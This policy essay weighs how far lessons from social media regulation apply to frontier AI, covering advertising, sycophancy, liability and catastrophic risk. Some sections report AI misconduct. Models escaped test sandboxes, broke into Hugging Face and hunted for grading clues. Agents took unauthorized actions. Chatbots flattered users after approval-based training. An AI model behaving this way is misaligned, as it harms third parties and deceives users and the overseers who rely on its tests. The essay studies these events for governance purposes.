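# Where the comparison with social media holds and fails for governing frontier AI

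## The argument that AI must not repeat the story of social media

Many legislators, researchers and campaigners argue that governments regulated social media too late and must not repeat the mistake with artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before its risks became real. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) reported that members of both parties at the hearing shared this sentiment. More than three years later, people still make the argument in much the same words, though social media law has since changed.

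### The two technologies

A social media platform, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), is a service on which users post material and software chooses what other users see. *Beyond Social Media Analogues* (2024), an essay by the law professor Gregory Dickinson on how courts should treat such services, describes how they usually work: users write on their own pages, visitors comment there, and the company combines everyone's posts into a personal feed for each user, mixed with targeted advertisements. Software does nearly all the choosing, and it is designed to maximize views and clicks.

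Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The most common kind, a language model, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. One model can answer questions, write software or tutor a child. The best-known products are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that produces general output, adapts to many tasks and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). With frontier AI, the company's own model writes the material that the user reads.

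Some products also combine the two technologies. In 2023 Snapchat put a chatbot based on ChatGPT at the top of its paying users' lists of friends.

### A short history of social media law

- **1996:** The US Congress passes the Communications Decency Act. Its Section 230 shields online services from most liability for what their users post.
- **2004:** Facebook opens to students at Harvard.
- **2018:** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, begins to apply.
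- **2022:** The EU adopts the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms with the strictest duties for the largest ones.
- **2023:** The United Kingdom passes the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for tackling illegal material and for protecting children.
- **December 2025:** Australia becomes the first country to bar under-16s from social media.
- **August 2026:** Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agrees to pay up to $18 billion to settle US states' claims over teenage addiction.

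The GDPR came fourteen years after Facebook's launch and the DSA eighteen, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The late measures have also run into difficulties. *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, a year into Australia's age limit, Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts, but the regulator had found most teenagers still using social media and Reddit was challenging the law in the country's highest court. Meta's settlement with American states came three years after 29 states had sued. *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports that it covers 48 states, spreads the money over ten years, and requires changes such as default time limits and the disabling of "like" counts.

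Section 230 fits badly with a story of delay. Congress passed it eight years before Facebook existed, and it protected online services from lawsuits. A more accurate account is that American lawmakers protected the industry early but were slow to impose duties on it.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments waited while social media platforms grew.
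2. Serious harm followed.
3. By the time governments acted, the companies were too entrenched to correct.
4. AI resembles social media in the relevant ways.
5. So governments should act on AI now.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the past, and evidence about social media can support or undermine them. Premise 4 is about how alike the two technologies are, so evidence about social media alone cannot establish it. Someone could accept all of the history and still reject the conclusion because they think AI is a different kind of technology.

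The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that earlier rules would have worked better than the late ones did. Late regulation may have failed because it was late, but it may also have failed because the problem was hard or because lawmakers chose poor tools. In those last two cases, passing the same law ten years earlier would have helped little.

Supporters stress different steps of the argument. Carlton and Neikrie, who worked for two groups campaigning for social media reform, focus on entrenchment. They see a "narrow window" before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) becomes so entangled with the economy and politics that nobody can hold its makers to account. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, similarly notes that privacy laws came long after the platforms had settled on their business models. Luca Belli,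 who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, spends much of the essay on premise 4, arguing that chatbot companies run their own safety tests and ask the public to trust the results, as the platforms did. Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, make the academic version of the argument and try to explain why regulation was delayed. They blame the treatment of innovation as a guiding principle of policy, faith in self-regulation and the lack of a dedicated regulator.

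The history of social media also offers lessons other than the need to act quickly. In *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank first warns against rules about speech. In 2015, nearly three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that the platforms favored liberal views, and agreement on regulation broke down. Frank worries that content rules for AI would end the same way. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, rejects the argument from social media altogether.

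### A test for each lesson

The argument depends on which ways count as "relevant ways" in premise 4. A workable test is that a lesson from social media applies to AI only if what caused the outcome in social media is also at work in AI.

Meta agreed in a settlement to disable "like" counts, which show teenagers how others judge their photographs and bring them back to check the score. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no audience or score, so this remedy would not help there. The settlement's time limits might work better, since children can also spend long hours with chatbots, but one would first have to know what keeps them there. *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports experts' view that the settlement's protections do not carry over easily, because young people use the two technologies differently.

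A lesson that fails the test may still be good policy, but it needs other support, such as the record of medicines or aircraft, or direct evidence about AI.

### Appel's feature-by-feature comparison

Ruth Appel, then a communication researcher at Stanford, gave the most systematic account of the similarities in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024). The paper compares applications such as ChatGPT and Claude with platforms such as Facebook and X by their "affordances", the features that characterize a medium. Appel took several from the linguist Herbert Clark's work on face-to-face conversation, added others, and marked each as present or absent. Of the 21 features, 12 match and 9 differ.

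| Group | Features that match | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | People and systems produce content in separate places; the medium records what users do; it adapts to them; it covers any subject; it learns patterns from data; it hides its complexity; its decisions are opaque | AI is itself the conversation partner; it does not connect users to each other; it works by dialogue; it usually gives one output; it does not serve content endlessly; it has many functions |
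| Control | Someone moderates the content; users decide how to act; users can express themselves | Moderation of AI is mostly invisible; it happens before the user sees anything; users cannot send and receive at the same time |
| Immediacy | Responses are almost instant; the medium soon recedes into the background | None |

Appel also lists differences in context. Social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, while the leading AI companies leaned towards subscriptions when Appel wrote. Belli notes that this gap has since narrowed, because ChatGPT now shows advertisements to some users. Appel adds that generative models give varying answers to the same request, which complicates auditing, and that the law on liability and copyright is unsettled. Appel still judges that, for regulation, most of the differences are of degree rather than kind.

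The table alone cannot support that judgment. Its yes-or-no entries cannot show differences of degree, and the count of 12 against 9 does not mean much because the features are so unequal in importance. Separation in space is one row, and AI shares it with the telephone and the postal service. Whether a medium can serve many functions is also one row, but for frontier AI it may matter more than all the others combined.

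The shared features that do most of the work in Appel's case are moderation and opacity. Both kinds of company must decide what content to allow, and outsiders cannot see how they decide. From there Appel reaches four recommendations:

- **Counter bias and the perception of bias.** The means include transparency, independent oversight boards, access for outside researchers, democratic input and more choice for users.
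- **Address specific concerns.** Youth wellbeing and election integrity are the main examples. AI companies should also invest in trust and safety teams, which at social media companies have learned to answer abuse with warnings, strikes and bans.
- **Promote computational social science.** Such research combines computing with the study of behavior, and it would test whether the other measures work.
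- **Take a more global perspective.** Companies need local expertise in the countries they serve, where neglect can end in violence.

The first recommendation shows how a similarity can mislead as well as inform. In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and critics accused the company of anti-conservative bias, as critics had accused Facebook almost a decade before. By Appel's own account, however, there was no evidence of anti-conservative bias on social media, whereas multiple studies had found left-leaning bias in models such as ChatGPT. Facebook had a problem of trust, but a company whose model is politically biased also has to change the model, which an oversight board will not do.

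*Position* (Appel, 2025), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the same four recommendations. Their scope is narrow because Appel set out to compare content moderation, and most of the harms at the center of frontier AI law fall outside it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model could contribute to such an incident by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. None of the 21 features bears directly on these risks. Appel's comparison may be sound for chatbots and elections but still leave open whether social media offers any lessons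 about catastrophes.

### What a comparison selects and what it hides

Using social media as the model for AI affects which problems people look for. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, studied this effect in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), which collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool, a weapon and the new electricity. Another is "frontier", which suggests danger, opportunity and unregulated land. Social media is not on the list, though "misinformation amplifier" comes close.

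The review's clearest example is data. People who compare data to oil think of it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it and that countries compete for. They tend not to ask how companies obtained it. People who call data a form of labor do ask, and conclude that the users who generate it have a claim to own it. The two comparisons lead to very different proposed laws.

Maas is careful not to overstate such effects. In a 2011 experiment, participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" favored law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. The metaphor shifted opinion, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

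Maas asks of any analogy which features it highlights, which it obscures and what follows for policy. The comparison with social media highlights children, speech, attention and personal data, so age limits, transparency reports and access for researchers look like the natural tools. It obscures what can go wrong before the public uses a product, such as the theft of a model from its developer or a dangerous experiment inside the company. A comparison with nuclear weapons has the opposite fault. It highlights rivalry between states and the spread of dangerous capabilities, but is little help to the parent of a lonely teenager. Maas suggests asking which frame is useful for which purpose, rather than looking for the one correct metaphor.

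Dickinson's essay is more skeptical of analogy, but it argues against reasoning from older things to social media and does not discuss whether social media is a good guide to AI. The essay responds to laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' freedom to remove users' posts. One federal appeals court likened a platform to a parade, whose organizers may exclude messages they dislike, and ruled against the Florida law. Another likened it to a shopping mall, whose owner may have to tolerate leafleting, and upheld the Texas law. Both comparisons came from earlier US Supreme Court rulings, and Dickinson objects that the Supreme Court had never explained why parades and malls deserve different treatment. Without that explanation, nobody can tell which similarities matter. A platform also fits more than one comparison, since its curated feed resembles a newspaper or a parade and its users'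 own pages resemble a public square.

Dickinson preferred to ask directly whether the platforms had become so dominant, and so important to public debate, that the law could force them to carry everyone's messages. The essay concedes that the legal doctrine for answering this is poorly developed and that such duties are burdensome. The Supreme Court still relied on analogy in its July 2024 ruling. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority compared platforms to newspapers and parade organizers. But it applied the comparison to curated feeds and faulted both lower courts for failing to examine the laws' full range of applications, which partly supports Dickinson's view that a platform's parts should be examined separately before the platform is judged.

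The advice to consider different cases separately is even more apt for frontier AI, because a single model may serve as a homework tutor, a companion, a programmer and a tool for finding flaws in other people's computer systems. Experience with social media may be a good guide to governing AI companions but of no help in governing the search for flaws.

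## Advertising and engagement in feeds and chatbots

Critics often blame the harms of social media on how platforms earn money. If they are right, the lesson applies to an AI product only if its maker earns money in a similar way. AI companies have several sources of income, and each gives them a different reason to care how long people use their products.

### The feed business

The early web had no easy way to charge a reader a few cents for a page, and people expected free access, so websites sold advertising. Social media companies took up the same model, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recount in *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay from 2024. It works as a cycle:

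1. The company gives the service away, which attracts as many users as possible.
2. It records what they click, watch, share and skip.
3. From these records, its software predicts how each user would react to each available post.
4. The software ranks the posts by those predictions and shows the highest first.
5. Users who find the feed absorbing stay longer.
6. The company sells the extra time to advertisers and uses the extra data to improve its predictions.

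In simplified form, the ranking in step 4 gives each post a score:

score = a × P(click) + b × P(comment) + c × P(share) + d × expected viewing time

Each P is a predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights a to d. Suppose it gives clicks a weight of 1, comments a weight of 5, and everything else a weight of 0. A post about a neighbor's garden, with a 10 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.15. An insulting post about a politician, with an 8 percent chance of a click and a 6 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.38 and appears first, even if most of the comments are complaints.

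The formula has no term for whether users are glad to have seen the post. Someone can follow a quarrel for half an hour and regret it afterwards, but the company still counts the half hour as a success. Schneier and Sanders cite research in which posts expressing the most animosity toward political opponents got the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter. That finding shows what the formula rewards, but not how many users would have preferred other posts on reflection, since some people enjoy hostile ones. A company could ask users what they value and add their answers to the score, but it would lose revenue if they then spent less time on the feed.

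### The chatbot business

Chatbot companies first made money from subscriptions, business contracts, and usage fees, which software developers pay according to how much text a model processes. Under a flat subscription, longer sessions add to the company's costs but not its revenue. A feed can fill another half hour cheaply because other users wrote the posts, but a chatbot company must pay for the computing behind every answer. It wants subscribers to renew, which is different from wanting them to spend more time online. Usage fees do reward heavier use, but customers can see what that use costs them.

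Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4 percent. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the other users' conversations. The company began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan and 25 more countries* (2026).

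The company set out its rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026):

- Ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans have none.
- Ads carry a label, stand apart from the answer and do not influence it.
- OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks.
- Accounts that belong to under-18s, by the user's own statement or OpenAI's estimate, get no ads. Nor do conversations about health, mental health or politics.
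- Users can turn off personalization. Those on the Free plan can refuse ads altogether in return for fewer daily messages.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), adds a promise relevant to step 5 of the feed business: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. The test began with logged-in adults, but Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that US advertisers could also reach logged-out users. A rule that depends on the age attached to an account may not protect someone who is logged out.

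Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August, or about $250 million a quarter. That is roughly 2.5 percent of the $10 billion in total third-quarter revenue reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The pressure to increase that percentage may grow as the company prepares to go public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users.

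Ads in ChatGPT may resemble search ads more than ads in a feed. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. Someone who compares hotels for five minutes could therefore bring OpenAI more ad revenue than someone who chats idly all evening. This weakens the comparison with feeds, though more conversations still create more chances to show an ad.

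### How training on approval produces flattery

Even without advertising, a company that depends on subscription renewals needs users to like its chatbot's answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy".

Developers can unintentionally train a model to flatter users. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may reward correctness, another safety, and another user approval. If users give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers more often than to accurate but unwelcome ones, giving approval more weight will make the model more agreeable.

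In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

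OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It started restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking future releases.

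A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click, because it records a momentary reaction. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT carried no advertising until nine months later, so a ban on chatbot advertising would not have prevented this failure, though a required test for sycophancy might have.

Flattery extends beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Voters had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong, but the models on average cleared them in 51 percent of cases. Reddit votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, and the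 researchers note that the human answers in their study probably reflect American norms.

The same paper reports two experiments on the effects. In the first, 804 people read about an invented dispute, followed by either a flattering or a more critical answer. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to make amends. Participants in both experiments still rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore choose the flattering model. The experiments measured people's intentions right after one exchange, not whether anyone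 actually withheld an apology or came to depend on the chatbot.

Tests that use one neutral wording may also understate flattery. *SyPS* (2026) found that flattery depends partly on how users phrase their question, for instance whether they express distress or a wish for validation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of psychologically harmed users. Because the analysis started with people who had been harmed, it cannot show how often flattery harms ordinary users.

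### Schneier and Sanders's five attributes

Schneier and Sanders argue that social media has harmed society through five attributes that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They wrote before ChatGPT had any ads, and later developments support some parts of the comparison better than others.

They predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertising into conversations, and that users would struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. OpenAI now runs such advertising, with labels meant to prevent this confusion. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes another format the company is testing, "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business has paid for. The user chooses to start the conversation, but the persuasion then takes the form of a chat.

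The comparison is strongest on surveillance. According to a Consumer Reports analysis cited by Schneier and Sanders, more than 2,200 companies tracked each Facebook user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. A chatbot company needs less outside help. Belli points out that a social media platform has to infer from clicks on dog pictures that someone may own a dog, while chatbot users state their preferences directly, along with their secrets and medical problems. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, but it uses them to choose ads. It also offers advertisers a tracking pixel, which is code on their own websites that reports what visitors do there.

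The comparison fails on virality. A post reaches millions because users and ranking software pass it on, but a chatbot's answer goes to one person. AI can still generate content that spreads on other platforms. Schneier and Sanders cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT, which depended on Twitter to reach an audience. That is a reason to regulate how platforms handle automated accounts, but it is little help in deciding how to regulate chatbots.

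Chatbots can lock users in because an assistant that knows a user's life is hard to replace, but leaving ChatGPT does not mean leaving friends behind, as leaving Facebook does. Schneier and Sanders also feared that OpenAI would become another Meta. So far, OpenAI has a strong rival. Anthropic reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

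### Companion chatbots

Some services, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell attachment itself by giving users an artificial friend or partner to talk to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that each has millions of active users. Estimates of use among teenagers depend heavily on the question asked. In a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers, described in Issues in Science and Technology (2025), 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, a figure that includes anyone who tried one out of curiosity. Brookings cites another report in which 15 percent used chatbots for companionship.

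Evidence that these services cause loneliness or dependence is suggestive but weak. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* describes two studies. In a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab, heavy daily users became lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But if participants chose how much to chat, randomization doesn't show that heavy use caused these changes, because heavy users may have been different from the start. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed more than 1,100 companion users at a single point in time. Those who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they confided a great deal and had little human support. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots made them unhappy or they turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy.

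Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, asks which social media rules would work for AI companions, at a time when families have linked several suicides to chatbots. Wu finds that age restrictions and "notice-and-takedown", under which a company removes material after someone reports it, could be applied to harmful content. Both depend on imperfect enforcement technology. Notice-and-takedown is also difficult because usually the only person who can report a companion's message is the user who is attached to that companion. Wu expects antitrust measures and lawsuits to help against addictive design but is unsure about legislation. Social media regulation does not cover the social power that companions accumulate, or the effects on society if very many people have them, so both need new solutions.

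China's rules for humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. They cover "sustained emotional interaction" but largely leave providers to decide what that means. Just Security reports that the country's three leading AI companies responded by removing custom characters and leaving their general assistants unchanged. But people also confide in general assistants. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said users were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT far more than a year earlier.

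### Business customers and laboratories

Companion services and free chatbots are the AI products most like social media, but much of the industry's money comes from elsewhere. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that businesses provided more than half of the company's revenue, according to Sina's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). A firm pays for a programming tool to get work done, and no advertiser is paying for its employees' attention. The supplier may still gain from wasteful use, and the model may still praise a bad design. But both would cost the firm money, and it can compare rival products and has good reason to check the results.

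The comparison is weaker still for a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because the developer isn't using it to retain subscribers or sell advertising. If the developer takes risks with such a model, it is more likely to be trying to save money or get ahead of a competitor, and limits on advertising or addictive design would not affect either motive. Flattery could still matter, because a model trained to win approval may produce reports that an experiment worked even when it didn't.

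## Diffuse social harm and sudden irreversible harm

Most complaints about social media concern diffuse harm, which is small or uncertain for each person but accumulates across many people and over time. Laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53 mainly address catastrophic harm, meaning very large harm from one event or a short chain of events. Courts and regulators need different tools for the two kinds of harm, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the other.

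### How small effects add up

Suppose that psychologists measure symptoms of depression on a scale and treat people above a certain score as needing clinical attention. Scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and 10 percent of people are above the threshold. A new product then raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a unit for the usual spread of a measurement across people. For men's height it is roughly 7 centimeters, so 0.05 of it is less than half a centimeter.)

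Before the change, the threshold was 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Afterwards it is only 1.23 above the new average, and the share of people beyond it rises:

P(Z > 1.28) = 10.0%

P(Z > 1.23) = 10.9%

Among 100 million users, that is about 900,000 more people above the threshold. Yet almost nobody would notice a change, because a person at the 50th percentile would move only to the 52nd percentile of the old distribution.

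These numbers are invented, and it takes studies to determine whether social media has an effect of this size. The calculation also assumes that the product affects everyone equally. If it instead had no effect on 95 percent of users and raised the scores of a random 5 percent by a full standard deviation, the average shift would still be 0.05, but 11.4 percent of people would now exceed the threshold, which is more than 1.4 million extra cases. The two situations would look the same in a study that reports only the average, though the first calls for changing the whole product and the second for protecting a vulnerable minority.

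### Where liability works and where it fails

Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm after it has happened. In principle, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The main obstacle with diffuse harm is proving what caused it. In the first example, 10.9 million users end up above the threshold, but 10 million of them would have been there anyway. The chance that the product pushed any one of them over is therefore about 8 percent, while civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare vehicles with social media in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers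 at once. With social media, attribution is extremely hard and the research remains contested.

A claim on behalf of a whole population avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody has to show which 900,000 people the product harmed. The American states took roughly this approach against Meta. Meta can also afford to pay $18 billion over ten years and is still in business, so liability could still lead it to change its product, even though it came late.

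A catastrophe reverses the difficulty. Its cause may be easier to establish, but the company may be unable to pay. Economists call such a company "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that firms as well as individuals can face judgments larger than their assets and insurance combined. Imagine a company with $20 billion in assets that plans a risky test:

- The test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $500 million.
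- A precaution that costs $100 million would remove the risk. For society, it is well worth the money.
- The company can lose at most its $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million. On financial grounds alone, it will skip the precaution.

In Shavell's (2005) model, people with too few assets therefore engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care when they do. The model is about individuals, though Shavell expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms. The model supports safety rules, because a rule that requires the $100 million precaution in advance applies however little the company owns. Requiring the company to hold more assets or buy insurance would also help, but only up to what it or its insurer could pay.

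Safety rules work only if the regulator knows which precautions are effective, and developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. A badly chosen rule costs money without making anyone safer. The argument for safety rules over liability also doesn't apply to every AI accident. SB 53 covers harm above $1 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in a single quarter. Liability could deter OpenAI from causing a $1 billion accident, but not one that cost trillions.

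It is also hard to learn how to prevent catastrophes by trial and error. Regulators can improve car safety by studying thousands of crashes every year. If an AI catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there would be about a one-in-three chance of a decade passing without one, and many people would then conclude that the danger was imaginary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, while acknowledging that experts disagree on how likely this is.

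### The main routes to catastrophic harm

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence published before December 2025. Three of the risks it covers could lead to a catastrophe: cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI to find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. In one competition, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first. The experts could not say which side would gain more, or establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or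 more severe overall.

The concern about biological weapons is that a model could give a novice knowledge that once required years of training. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. OpenAI has warned that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment would still stop such a person. A failure to rule out danger is weaker evidence than a recorded attack, but waiting for an attack before acting would mean accepting the first one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the evidence differs from risk to risk, and that misuse and crime are already more visible in real incidents.

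Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would require. But models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. The report also noted that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself in the real world, but such an attack was reported within five months.

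### Escapes from test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No person had directed them to do this. They were looking for answers to the test and clues about how OpenAI would grade it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the incident the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

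OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI later made the connection and disclosed it on July 21.

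Ten days later, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported a similar disclosure from Anthropic. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online. MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong.

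People disagree about what the escapes mean. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that took part in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, felt that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objected that self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worried that investigators who concentrate on the model's behavior instead of managers' decisions may build the company's legal defense for it. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident.

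None of these escapes was a catastrophe. OpenAI stopped the tests and regained control, and the agents took only limited private data from Hugging Face. Ordinary liability could handle harm on this scale, since the cause is known and the responsible company can pay. Hugging Face did, however, first need OpenAI to identify itself. The escapes matter more as evidence about how a larger accident could begin.

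These incidents also expose a gap in the comparison with social media. A feed cannot harm the public until it reaches users, but the models involved caused harm before their developers had released them, as MacCarthy and Beier stress. A law modeled on social media regulation, with duties that begin when a product has many users, would therefore have applied too late even if legislators had passed it years earlier.

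### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o within days of finding that its update flattered users. It could not have done so with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. If a danger comes to light after such a model is released, the developer can warn the public, publish a safer version and delete the original from its website, but the copies other people have downloaded will still work. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring.

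Social media companies face this problem only in part. They cannot retrieve a photograph that users have already saved, but they can change the ranking software for all their users at once. They can therefore reverse a ranking decision that harmed a teenager, although the harm itself may be permanent.

A release that nobody can reverse may still be a good one. Open-weight models help researchers and poorer organizations, and they give defenders tools that no supplier can cut off. Responding to the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If an open model can already help with a certain kind of attack, releasing a second one with the same ability adds less danger. The first open release of a new and dangerous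 ability therefore needs the most care, when people have the least experience of how others will use it.

### Sudden harm from social media, gradual harm from AI

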